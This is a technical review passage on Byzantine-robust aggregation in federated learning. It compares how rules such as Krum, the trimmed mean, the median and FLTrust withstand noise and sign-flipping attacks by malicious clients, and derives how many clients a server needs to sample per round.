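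Beyond this zone the weight falls quickly. If h = 0.5M, an update with eᵢ = 3M has a score of 4 and keeps 13.5% of its weight, while one with eᵢ = 4M keeps 0.25%. With a million parameters and s = 1, noise with σ = 0.01 has a squared distance of about 100. Its score is therefore near 200, and it gets practically no weight.

An attacker can stay inside the zone, but this limits the damage in one round (own derivation). If six of 20 clients all send the same vector at 1.58 times the median distance, they shift the mean by 6 × 1.58/20, or about 0.47 times that distance. If they send independent noise of the same length, they shift it by only √6 × 1.58/20, or about 0.19 times that distance. Colluders could also move r, and Al-Masri leaves tests of adaptive and colluding attackers to future work.

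A second version replaces the fixed factor of 2 in step 5 with one that varies between 0.2 and 4, depending on the highest score in the round. It performed about the same as the fixed version.

### Bayesian weights without an attacker count

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability πᵢ that each client is honest. The server does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and that number can change between rounds.

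1. Start with high values of πᵢ, the plain mean c of the updates, and their average squared distance V from c.
2. For each update, compute the likelihood pᵢ = exp(−‖uᵢ − c‖²/2V)/√(2πV), where the π under the root is the usual constant.
3. Replace each πᵢ with 1/(1 + o/pᵢ), where o is the estimated ratio of malicious to honest clients, (n − Σπᵢ)/Σπᵢ.
4. Recompute c and V as averages weighted by πᵢ.
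5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values settle, and return c.

A distant noise vector gets a low pᵢ and therefore a low weight. The low weight moves c towards the honest updates and reduces V, so the noise gets even less weight in the next pass. Each pass computes only one distance per update.

The published algorithm starts with every πᵢ equal to 1, which makes o zero. Step 3 then returns 1 for every client, so the result would remain the plain mean. An implementation therefore has to start with slightly lower values. The formula also depends on the scale of the updates, because doubling all of them halves every pᵢ.

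The method approximates the solution to a harder problem, which is to find the n − b updates closest to their own average. Karakulev and colleagues prove that an exact solution is (n, b, κ)-robust with κ = 4(1 + b/(n − 2b)). For 6 attackers among 20 clients, κ is 7, slightly better than the bounds of 7.9 for the trimmed mean and 7.8 for Multi-Krum. The proof does not cover the approximation, and the exact solution requires knowing the number of attackers.

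### Comparing updates with trusted data

FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues introduced, gives the server a small set of clean examples called the root dataset. They suggest that about 100 examples can be enough, which staff could collect and label by hand. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Train the current model on the root dataset to get a reference update u₀.
2. Compute the cosine similarity cᵢ between each client update and u₀.
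3. Set the client's trust score to cᵢ if it is positive and to zero otherwise.
4. Rescale every client update to the length of u₀.
5. Average the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

The trust score depends only on an update's direction, and rescaling removes differences in length, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a longer vector. The server leaves u₀ out of the average because it would have the maximum score of 1, even though a small root dataset may not represent all the clients' data.

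Zero-mean Gaussian noise barely affects this rule (own derivation). Suppose the reference update varies as much as a client's, with ‖g‖ = 0.5 and s = 1.

1. An honest update then has a typical similarity of 0.2 to u₀, so 14 honest clients have a total score of about 2.8.
2. With a million parameters, a noise vector's similarity to u₀ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. Half of the noise vectors therefore get a score of zero, and the average score is 0.0004.
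3. Six noise vectors have a total score of about 0.0024, or less than 0.1% of the total.

This result does not depend on σ. Replacing an update with weak noise can mislead Krum and stall the median, but it gives the attacker no advantage here because the noise's direction is still random.

FLTrust can also work when most clients are malicious, since the server does not rely on the majority. Cao and colleagues bound the error for any number of attackers, but their proof assumes a strongly convex loss and a root dataset from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound also grows with √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| is the number of root examples. With a million parameters and 100 root examples, the main term multiplies the gradient noise by about 189. This makes the guarantee too loose to be useful for a large network, so the evidence for FLTrust is mainly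 experimental.

In the method of Kritharakis and colleagues, the server measures the loss of each client's model on its own trusted data, splits the losses into a low and a high group, and averages the models in the low group. Strong noise gives a model a high loss, which makes the model easy to exclude. But the split can fail when attackers differ greatly in strength. If honest losses are near 0.5 and two attackers have losses of 5 and a million, the natural split puts the attacker with a loss of 5 in the same group as the honest clients. The rule also makes two groups when no client is malicious, so it may discard honest models.

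Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *FedReason*, use a language model to choose the aggregation rule. Every ten rounds, it examines the clients' models by running code on the server, tests a few candidate rules on 500 labelled images, and writes a short aggregation program. If the program fails, the server uses FedAvg for that round, and strong Gaussian noise in even one such round could ruin the model. They tested the method against sign flipping and label flipping.

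## Measured accuracy by rule and by share of malicious clients

The calculations so far predict that strong, independent noise ruins a plain average but barely affects a robust rule that allows for enough attackers. Published experiments mostly match these predictions. They also show that some robust rules themselves lower accuracy more than the attack does, and that setting the tolerance k one too low can lower accuracy by 50 percentage points. In nearly all of these experiments, every client takes part in every round.

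### Three malicious clients among ten

Al-Masri compared FedTether with five other rules under three attacks. Ten clients trained a small image classifier for 25 rounds on CIFAR-10, split unevenly among them (α = 0.3). Three clients were malicious and, in the Gaussian attack, replaced their updates with large random vectors. The table shows the percentage accuracy after the last round, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. Random guessing would give 10%.

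| Rule | Gaussian noise | ALIE | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 9.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.6 | 59.0 | 47.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71.3 | 49.2 | 46.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 72.6 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 72.6 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| FedTether, fixed | 72.4 | 68.5 | 60.0 |
| FedTether, adaptive | 72.8 | 67.8 | 60.0 |

All the rules that withstood the noise scored between 71.3% and 72.8%. Each rule's accuracy varied by about 2 points from seed to seed, so the differences between rules are too small to rank them.

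The rules rank very differently under the other two attacks. FedAvg comes last under Gaussian noise but practically ties with FedTether for first place under ALIE, while Multi-Krum drops from the leading group to last place. ALIE keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones, so Multi-Krum may select them over updates from honest clients with unusual data. Every rule that withstood Gaussian noise scored lower under both other attacks, so the noise was the easiest of the three attacks for these rules.

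Sign flipping hurt FedAvg less than noise did because the malicious clients reversed their updates without enlarging them. If 30% of clients are malicious and all honest updates equal g, the mean is (7g − 3g)/10 = 0.4g, which has the same direction as g (own derivation). FedAvg's 55.1% accuracy under sign flipping is far above the 10% expected from random guessing, although Al-Masri describes it as near-random.

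Al-Masri tested his own method, although he kept its settings the same in every experiment. Multi-Krum had an advantage over FedTether because it received the true number of attackers. The ALIE attack was also weaker than the original because each malicious client worked alone, without the others' updates.

Al-Masri varied the number of attackers only under the ALIE attack. With four attackers among ten clients, accuracy was 14.8% for Multi-Krum, 31.8% for the median and 56.6% for FedTether. Krum's condition n > 2k + 2 requires at least eleven clients when k = 4, so Multi-Krum had no guarantee in this test.

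### The cost of a wrong tolerance setting

Three noise values among ten should not harm a trimmed mean that discards three values per side. The collapse to 9.6% therefore more likely came from a trim count that was too low than from large updates dominating the symmetric trim, which is Al-Masri's explanation. He ran all the rules in Flower, a federated learning framework. Kritharakis and colleagues, who also used Flower, call a trim fraction of 0.2 the default, which removes only two values per side with ten clients. If Al-Masri kept the default, noise reached about a quarter of the parameters in every round, by the calculation in the previous section.

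*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* shows how much setting the trim count k one too low can affect accuracy. Sixteen clients trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 using the trimmed mean, with every k from 0 to 7. Either no clients were malicious, or four uploaded a vector drawn from N(0, 5) in place of their model. The table gives accuracy in per cent for fairly even data (α = 10) and very uneven data (α = 0.1).

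| k | No attackers, even data | No attackers, uneven data | 4 attackers, even data | 4 attackers, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 79.5 | 62.3 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 79.6 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 77.7 | 47.3 | 75.8 | 49.8 |
| 6 | 77.9 | 45.3 | 74.4 | 47.7 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

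With four attackers, reducing k from 4 to 3 lowers accuracy by 50 points on even data and 43 on uneven data. Yet at k = 3, noise remains in only 2/2⁴, or 12.5%, of the parameters (own derivation), those where all four noise values lie on the same side of the honest ones. At k = 2, it also remains where the noise values split three to one, which raises the share to 62.5%. At k = 1 or 0, it remains in every parameter.

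Noise in one in eight parameters was therefore enough to ruin most of the training. This supports the explanation of Al-Masri's result, in which about one in four parameters would have contained noise.

Setting k too high lowers accuracy much less than setting it too low. On even data, accuracy is the same at k = 5 as at k = 4, and 1.8 points lower at k = 7. On uneven data, the loss is 4.8 points at k = 5 and 10.9 points at k = 7. With 16 clients and k = 7, only the two middle values remain, so the last row also gives the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median.

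The theory in the same paper predicts this pattern. Training can diverge if k is below the number of attackers. If k is above that number, the paper proves that the worst-case squared length of the final gradient is at least G²k/(n − b − k), where G² bounds the variance between honest clients' gradients. For 16 clients and 4 attackers, k/(n − b − k) rises from 0.5 at k = 4 to 1.4 at k = 7. Because G² multiplies this factor, setting k too high does more harm when the clients' data differ more.

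An operator who is unsure of the number of attackers should therefore set k too high rather than too low. On uneven data without attackers, however, k = 4 reduces accuracy from 65.6% to 48.5%.

The trimmed mean with k = 4 was more accurate on uneven data with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%), possibly because it discarded fewer honest values (own derivation). For each parameter, the rule removes eight of the 16 values. Without attackers, all eight are honest, so the rule discards half of the honest values. With four attackers, four of the eight are noise, so it discards only four of the 12 honest values. On even data, where discarding honest values does little harm, the attackers lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

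Other rules can react differently to a high k. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, compared results with k set to the true number of malicious clients and to the highest whole number below half of all clients. With the higher setting, the trimmed mean and Krum did poorly under some attacks, while the paper's own rule, TQ, kept about the same accuracy. TQ repeatedly averages the updates within a certain distance of its current estimate and ignores the rest. It calculates this distance from k, the coordinate-wise median and the typical deviation from that median.

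### Accuracy as the malicious fraction rises

How accuracy changes with the malicious fraction depends on the aggregation rule. Under strong noise, the plain mean's accuracy collapses with just one attacker. With 20 clients and σ = 200, one attacker gives each parameter of the mean a noise standard deviation of 200/20 = 10. Nine attackers raise it only to 30, because the standard deviation of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of attackers.

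The mean declines more gradually when the noise is weaker. In Yang and Imam's test with 48 malicious clients among 100, the mean failed completely on handwritten digits with σ = 10 but only partly with σ = 1. By the same formula, the noise in each parameter of the mean was about 0.69 with σ = 10 and 0.07 with σ = 1 (own derivation).

The accuracy of robust rules usually plateaus over a range of malicious-client shares. Wang and colleagues tested 20 clients on handwritten digits and 25 clients on CIFAR-10, with moderately uneven data in both cases. They gave trimmed mean, Krum and TQ the true number of attackers. The table shows percentage accuracy under Gaussian noise.

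| Rule | Digits, 5 of 20 malicious | Digits, 6 of 20 | Digits, 7 of 20 | CIFAR-10, 2 of 25 malicious | CIFAR-10, 3 of 25 | CIFAR-10, 4 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 96.5 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| TQ | 96.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.3 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
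| Krum | 95.8 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 51.2 |

No rule lost more than 1.6 points of accuracy as the number of attackers rose. On CIFAR-10, Krum was about 20 points less accurate than the geometric median, but two extra attackers barely changed Krum's accuracy. Since the noise had so little effect, most of that gap probably comes from Krum using a single update per round.

Accuracy plateaus because a rule that discards all the noise loses only the malicious clients' contributions. If it then averages the remaining honest updates, that average is typically a distance of s/√(n − b) from g. With 20 clients, this distance grows only from 0.23s with one attacker to 0.30s with nine (own derivation). The trimmed mean's accuracy declines slightly faster on CIFAR-10, perhaps because its k rises with the number of attackers, so it averages fewer of the 25 values (21 for k = 2 and 17 for k = 4).

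With a trimmed mean at fixed k, accuracy drops sharply between k and k + 1 attackers because noise enters the average. Multi-Krum has the same limit if it averages n − k updates. The drop may not appear in a graph if the experimenter raises k along with the number of attackers, as Wang and colleagues did.

The coordinate-wise median has no k, so its limit is a malicious share of about one half. Kritharakis and colleagues tested it at this limit with ten clients, five of them malicious. The clients had IID data, and the attackers began adding noise with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 1 in round 15 of 50. The following CIFAR-10 accuracies (%) are averages over the rounds after the attack began.

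| Rule | Without attack | With noise from 5 of 10 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean, 2 per side | 66.4 | 13.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 66.4 | 14.2 |
| Krum | 60.3 | 59.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| Loss on trusted data | 67.0 | 64.9 |

The median failed even though noise can have reached only a small share of its parameters (own derivation). With ten values, the median is the average of the 5th and 6th. Both are honest if the five noise values fall on both sides of the honest ones, so noise enters only when all five fall on the same side. With a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, a noise value is positive with probability 0.60, so this happens in 0.60⁵ + 0.40⁵, or about 9%, of the parameters. The trimmed mean was more exposed, because removing two values from each side leaves at least one of the five noise values in every parameter.

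Krum and Multi-Krum withstood the attack with half of the clients malicious. They used k = 5, although Krum's guarantee for ten clients holds only up to k = 3. They could still find the honest updates because the noise vectors were far from one another. In theory, Krum could withstand a much larger share of such attackers (own derivation), for example when 19 of 20 clients send strong zero-mean noise and k = 8, so that each score covers ten neighbours.

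1. The honest update is short compared with the noise, so its squared distance to each noise vector is about σ²d. Its score is 10σ²d.
2. A noise vector has one neighbour at that distance, the honest update. Its squared distance to any other noise vector is about 2σ²d.
3. Its score is therefore σ²d + 9 × 2σ²d = 19σ²d, and Krum returns the only honest update.

If all the attackers sent the same vector, the distances between their updates would be zero and Krum would choose that vector. Krum's high accuracy with five attackers out of ten therefore depends on the attackers' noise being independent. Even without shared noise, when the five attackers flipped the labels of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from about 98% without an attack to 48.7% for Krum and 49.8% for Multi-Krum.

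### Two ways to move the point of collapse

An extra step before aggregation can raise or lower the share of malicious clients at which the plateau ends. Wang and colleagues tested two such steps against inner-product manipulation on digits. One is bucketing, in which the server divides the updates into random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, five attackers among 20 clients can contaminate five of the ten averages if they all land in different groups. The robust rules failed with bucketing when more than four clients were malicious, although they could withstand at least six without it.

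The other step, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of its nearest neighbours. With this step, several rules stayed accurate even with nine malicious clients out of 20, provided the data were not too uneven. With six malicious clients and the most uneven data, the same rules failed, perhaps because honest updates then had malicious ones among their nearest neighbours.

Li and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients on CIFAR-10 with IID data and found that centred clipping and plain clustering were vulnerable to noise from just one of 20 clients. The median, the trimmed mean and clipped clustering tolerated most attacks well, especially when the share of malicious clients was low.

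Wang and colleagues prove that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the distance for nearby updates and linearly for distant ones. In their experiment on digits, a rule based on the Huber loss reached 96.6% accuracy with seven noisy clients among 20. The two groups' opposite results may come from different clipping thresholds or from the non-zero mean of Li and colleagues' noise.

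A formula that Wang and colleagues derive for this rule shows why independent noise is a mild test of it. Let δ = b/n, and let Δ be the length of the average of the unit vectors that point from the result towards the malicious updates. The squared error is then

δΔ²/(1 − (1 + Δ²)δ) × (variance of the honest updates).

For six attackers among 20, δ is 0.3, and the two extremes are as follows (own derivation).

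1. Independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so Δ² is about 1/6. The factor is 0.05/0.65, or about 0.077, and the error is 0.28s.
2. If all attackers send the same vector, Δ² is 1. The factor is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the error is 0.87s.

The measured accuracies fit this difference. With six attackers among 20 clients, the Huber rule reached 96.6% accuracy under Gaussian noise but 80.2% under inner-product manipulation, where every attacker sent −7 times the honest average.

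### Loss from the attack and loss from the rule

A rule that is inaccurate under attack may be just as inaccurate without attackers, so low accuracy alone does not prove that the attack succeeded. Li and colleagues measured both cases with 20 clients, five of which added noise with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1 to their updates in the attack. The following results are for CIFAR-10 and FedAvg-style training, in which each client takes 50 local steps per round. The non-IID split uses α = 0.1.

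| Rule | IID, no attack | IID, noise | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.2 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 72.0 | 71.9 | 27.1 | 21.8 |
| Geometric median | 72.9 | 71.9 | 28.0 | 26.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.7 | 75.4 | 57.6 | 42.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8 | 73.1 | 63.0 | 39.7 |
| Centred clipping | 80.0 | 24.7 | 63.4 | 17.2 |
| Clustering | 80.2 | 10.0 | 61.5 | 10.0 |
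| Clipped clustering | 79.7 | 78.8 | 62.5 | 48.6 |

On non-IID data without an attack, Krum is 36.3 points less accurate than the mean, and it loses another 5.3 points under noise. The median is 5.7 points less accurate than the mean without an attack and loses another 15.0 under noise. For clipped clustering, the two losses are 0.8 and 14.0 points. Krum's 21.8% accuracy under noise is therefore mainly due to how badly it suits non-IID data, while clipped clustering's 48.6% mainly reflects the attack.

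Part of the second loss would occur even with perfect filtering, because the model would train on 15 clients' data instead of 20. On non-IID data, the five excluded clients may hold most examples of some class. Li and colleagues would have needed another run with only the 15 honest clients to measure this part of the loss.

The test probably understates how much accuracy the trimmed mean loses without an attack. On handwritten digits, its accuracy without attackers matches that of the mean to two decimal places in all four combinations of training method and data split, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless Li and colleagues set k to zero when there were no attackers. A real operator doesn't know when there are no attackers and would have to keep k above zero all the time. In the 16-client experiment, which also used α = 0.1 for uneven data, k = 4 lowered accuracy by 17 points without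 an attack.

The geometric median's result is also odd. On IID data it scored close to Krum, although it normally combines all the updates and should come close to the mean. Li and colleagues suggest that distance-based rules tend to select a single update, which is true of Krum and the medoid but not usually of the geometric median. In tests by Al-Masri and by Wang and colleagues, the geometric median was among the best rules under Gaussian noise, so the low scores may come from the implementation or an inaccurate approximation of the median.

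In the 2018 test by Xie and colleagues, with 6 attackers among 20 clients, plain averaging failed under the noise. The geometric median and mean around median trained as if there were no attack. The coordinate-wise median and Multi-Krum were slightly slower, and Krum and the medoid did worst among the robust rules.

### How uneven data change the results

Uneven data reduces accuracy in almost every experiment, but how much depends on the attack. Wang and colleagues kept 6 of 20 clients malicious and increased the share of digits they sorted by label before distributing them. They assigned the remaining digits to clients at random.

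| Rule | Gaussian noise, 50% sorted | Gaussian noise, 70% sorted | Inner-product manipulation, 50% sorted | Inner-product manipulation, 70% sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 96.3 | 96.1 | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.5 | 93.0 | 75.4 | 15.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 94.6 | 92.7 | 86.8 | 9.2 |
| TQ | 96.6 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 95.8 |

Under Gaussian noise, the more uneven split lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for each of these rules. Under inner-product manipulation, it made accuracy collapse for models trained with the trimmed mean and the median. More uneven data increase the honest spread s, which attackers who all push in one direction can use to shift the result. Independent noise shifts it much less because, for each parameter, some noise values fall above the honest ones and others below, so they partly cancel.

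Accuracy also depends on the task. When Li and colleagues tested the median under noise on non-IID data, it reached 92.4% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 42.6% on CIFAR-10, so a test on digits alone would have missed most of the damage.

The robust rules were far less accurate when Li and colleagues repeated the tests with clients that sent the gradient from a single batch instead of the result of 50 local steps. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data with no attacker, the mean reached 81.2% accuracy, but Krum and the coordinate-wise median stayed at 10.0%, no better than guessing. Under noise, no rule exceeded 20.3%. Even on IID data, noise reduced the accuracy of the median from 78.8% to 10.0% and that of the trimmed mean from 82.1% to 16.3%, while clipped clustering reached 73.9%.

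The direction of the updates helps to explain this. Li and colleagues found that many pairs of honest single-batch gradients had a negative cosine similarity, whereas updates from 50 local steps on IID data pointed in almost the same direction. Single-batch gradients therefore have a large spread s compared with the length of their average g. This makes even a small bias in the median dangerous (own derivation):

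1. With mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.32, a noise value is positive with probability 0.62. Five of them shift the median upwards by 5 × 0.12, or about 0.6 ranks, on average.
2. If the 15 honest values are normally distributed, neighbouring values near the middle are about 0.17 standard deviations apart. The median therefore moves by about 0.1 honest standard deviations in every parameter.
3. Over all parameters, this adds up to a shift of about 0.1s, which is longer than g if s is more than ten times ‖g‖.

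Privacy noise also increases the spread of honest clients' updates, even when their data are similar. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), the trimmed mean reached 76.7% accuracy when a quarter of the clients were malicious, compared with 84% for training without attackers. When the clients also added Gaussian noise for privacy, its accuracy fell to about 65%, no better than the 65% to 68% that plain averaging reached under the same attack.

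## How the client sampling rate changes the risk

In most of the experiments above, all clients took part in every round, so the number of malicious updates never changed. When the server samples clients at random, that number varies from round to round. Even if malicious clients are a small minority overall, they can make up half of a small sample by chance, and one such round may be enough to ruin the model.

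### The malicious share of a random sample

If b of n clients are malicious and the server picks m at random, the number X of malicious clients in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

P(X = j) = C(b, j) × C(n − b, m − j) / C(n, m)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The calculation below (own derivation) assumes 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and samples of 10.

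1. There are C(100, 10), or about 1.731 × 10¹³, possible samples.
2. Of these, C(20, 5) × C(80, 5) = 15,504 × 24,040,016, or about 3.73 × 10¹¹, contain exactly five malicious clients. That is 2.15% of all samples.
3. Another 0.39% contain six or more, so at least half of the sample is malicious in about 2.5% of rounds.
4. The probability that this never happens in 100 rounds is 0.9745¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. It therefore happens at least once with a probability of about 92%.

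| Malicious clients among the 10 sampled | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 26.8% |
| 2 | 31.8% |
| 3 | 20.9% |
| 4 | 8.4% |
| 5 or more | 2.5% |

An operator who knows that 20% of clients are malicious might set the tolerance k to 2, the average number of malicious clients per sample. The table shows that 32% of rounds would have more than two. Krum allows at most k = 3 for ten updates, and 11% of rounds would have more than three.

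The number of sampled clients affects the risk much more than the sampling rate m/n. If 20% of clients are malicious, the chance that they fill at least half of a 10-client sample is 2.5% in a system of 100 clients and 3.3% in a system of a million. At a fixed rate of 10%, a system of 1,000 clients samples 100 of them, and the chance falls below one in a billion. In the 100-client system, doubling the sample from 10 to 20 lowers the chance that malicious clients fill at least half of the sample at least once in 100 rounds from 92% to about 6%. They can't fill half of a sample of 41 or more, because there are only 20 of them (own derivation).

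The operator does not always control the sample size. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) studies networks with satellite links, where each client is available only some of the time. It simulates 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, each with a 2% chance of taking part in a round. Malicious clients made up at least 33% of the participants in over 21% of rounds. A round has about four participants on average, and one malicious client among three is enough to reach that threshold.

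Malicious clients may also choose when to take part. If they make up 20% of the population but are available twice as often as honest clients, they will make up about 40/(40 + 80), or 33%, of each sample on average. The hypergeometric formula then understates the risk, because it assumes that every client is equally likely to be sampled.

### What one bad round does to the model

If a round includes more malicious updates than an aggregation rule tolerates, the rule's guarantee no longer holds, but the damage depends on the rule and the noise. An example is the coordinate-wise median of ten updates, five of which are independent zero-mean noise (own derivation).

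1. Noise enters only where all five noise values fall on the same side of the honest ones, which happens in 2/2⁵, or 6.25%, of parameters.
2. In those parameters, the median averages one honest value with the noise value nearest to zero. That noise value has a typical size of about 0.29σ, so the result moves by about 0.14σ.
3. In a model with a million parameters, this affects 62,500 of them, and the total shift has a length of about 0.14σ × √62,500, or 36σ.

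With σ = 200, one round moves the model by about 7,200, and the affected weights change by about 29 each. Weights that large can make a network's outputs and gradients useless, so later honest rounds may be unable to repair the model. With σ = 0.01, the shift is only about 0.36. If the honest spread s is 1, that is smaller than the usual difference between two honest updates, and training should continue almost undisturbed.

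Between these extremes, the model may not have time to recover before the next bad round. If each honest round removes 5% of the model's distance from its optimum, a model shifted to ten times its usual distance needs ln 10/0.051, or about 45, honest rounds to return. In the example with 20 malicious clients among 100, a bad round comes about every 39 rounds, so the model would rarely recover fully before the next one (own derivation).

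In a simulation by Maric and Abbas, sampling fewer clients made training worse under sign flipping, an attack that does not lengthen the malicious updates, but training did not collapse. The median's squared error settled near 0.01 with about six participants per round, compared with less than 0.001 with about 60.

Under strong independent noise, the rules differ widely in how many malicious updates they can tolerate. The following table applies the calculations from earlier sections to samples of ten clients drawn from a pool of 100, of which 20 are malicious (own derivation).

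| Rule | Malicious updates needed to break it | Chance per round | Chance in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1 | 90.5% | almost 100% |
| Multi-Krum, k = 3, averaging 7 updates | 4 | 11% | almost 100% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5 | 2.5% | 92% |
| Geometric median | 8 | 0.0024% | 0.24% |
| Krum, k = 3 | 10 | 0.000001% | 0.0001% |

Under independent Gaussian noise, Krum fails only when the sample contains no honest update, and the geometric median moves by about half the spread of the honest updates when five of the ten updates are noise. Five malicious clients are enough to defeat both rules if they share one noise vector, so random sampling is much less dangerous for Krum and the geometric median under independent noise than under a coordinated attack.

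### How many clients the server needs to sample

Allouah and colleagues analyse FedAvg with the mean replaced by any (m, k, κ)-robust rule, and work out how many clients the server must sample per round for the rule to keep its guarantee throughout training. If the server samples one client per round, training can succeed only if every sampled client is honest. When b of the n clients are malicious, the probability of this over T rounds is (1 − b/n)ᵀ. With 10% malicious clients, it falls to 1% after 44 rounds.

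For larger samples, let p be the probability with which the operator wants every round to contain at most k malicious clients. The setting k/m must lie between the malicious fraction b/n and one half. The condition is then

m ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(k/m, b/n),

where

D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, here those of two coins that land heads with probabilities x and y. It is zero when x = y and grows as they move apart, so the required sample is smaller when the tolerated share is well above the true one. If the required sample exceeds n clients, full participation is enough.

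The proof has three steps.

1. The probability that one sample contains k or more malicious clients is at most exp(−m × D(k/m, b/n)).
2. If m meets the condition, this is at most (1 − p)/T.
3. Over T rounds, these probabilities add up to at most 1 − p.

The operator still has to find values of m and k that fit together. Since k/m must stay below one half, the smallest possible sample comes from setting it just under that limit. Allouah and colleagues prove that a suitable k exists whenever m is at least

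ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D(1/2, b/n),

rounded up, plus 2. For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, the numerator is ln 200,000, or about 12.21. With 20% malicious clients, D(1/2, 0.2) = 0.223, and 12.21/0.223 is 54.7. Rounding up and adding 2 gives 57.

A second, higher threshold marks the point beyond which larger samples bring little further benefit:

max{1/(1/2 − b/n)², 3/(b/n)} × ln(4T/(1 − p)),

again rounded up, plus 2. The table gives both for 500 rounds and 99% confidence (own derivation from the published formulas).

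| Malicious fraction | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | about 600 | 1,223 |

The lower threshold rises steeply as the malicious fraction approaches one half, because a small deviation can then produce a malicious majority. If malicious clients take part twice as often as honest ones, raising their average share from 20% to 33%, the threshold rises from 57 to 210 clients per round. The number of rounds matters much less, since it appears inside a logarithm. With 20% malicious clients, training for 10,000 rounds raises the threshold from 57 to 71.

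Neither threshold depends on n, except that a server never needs to sample more than all the clients. If 10% of clients are malicious, a service with a million phones needs to sample 26 per round, the same number as a service with 1,000. If only 1% are malicious, the lower threshold is ten, well below the 50 to 5,000 devices that a typical cross-device system selects. This supports the view of Shejwalkar and colleagues that such systems face less danger than most experiments suggest. When they made 1% of clients malicious, accuracy under robust rules fell by less than one point in most settings.

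The lower threshold is conservative. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the formula gives a sample size of 57 per round, although any sample of 41 has an honest majority. With 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, sampling 31 per round keeps the number of malicious clients in the sample at or below k = 15 in all 500 rounds with a probability of about 99.7%, by the exact hypergeometric formula (own derivation). An operator who roughly knows b and n can therefore use a smaller sample by computing the exact probabilities.

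Allouah and colleagues also prove a limit from the other side and conclude that their threshold is nearly optimal. That result says that in a large population, samples below

ln(T/(3(1 − p))) / (D(1/2, b/n) + 2) − 1

miss the target whatever k is. For 20% malicious clients, 500 rounds and 99% confidence, this is only about 3.4. The two limits grow in the same way with the number of rounds, but in this example they leave a wide gap between 4 and 56 clients.

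### The remaining error and the value of larger samples

Keeping the number of malicious clients within k doesn't remove their influence. After many rounds, an error remains in the guarantee of the order of

(k/m) × (w²/H + G²),

where w² is the variance of the gradient noise on each client, H is the number of local steps, and G² bounds the variance between honest clients' true gradients. The error grows with the tolerated share and with both sources of honest spread. This form assumes a rule such as the trimmed mean, whose κ is of order k/m.

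The operator has to choose k for the worst of several hundred rounds, but the rule uses the same k in every round, which weakens the guarantee in ordinary ones (own derivation). With 10% malicious clients, a sample of 26 contains 2.6 of them on average, yet the condition requires k = 12. In a round with three malicious clients, the lower bound on κ from *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* is 3/(26 − 3 − 3) = 0.15 for k = 3 and 12/(26 − 3 − 12) ≈ 1.1 for k = 12.

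Larger samples reduce this problem because their share of malicious clients varies less. The following table gives the smallest k that meets the condition for a large population with 10% malicious clients, over 500 rounds at 99% confidence. The last column gives the lowest κ any rule can have when a round contains k malicious updates (own derivation).

| Clients sampled (m) | Smallest k | k/m | Lowest possible κ, k/(m − 2k) |
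|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 12 | 46% | 6.0 |
| 57 | 19 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 27 | 27% | 0.59 |
| 200 | 43 | 22% | 0.38 |
| 369 | 67 | 18% | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 147 | 15% | 0.21 |

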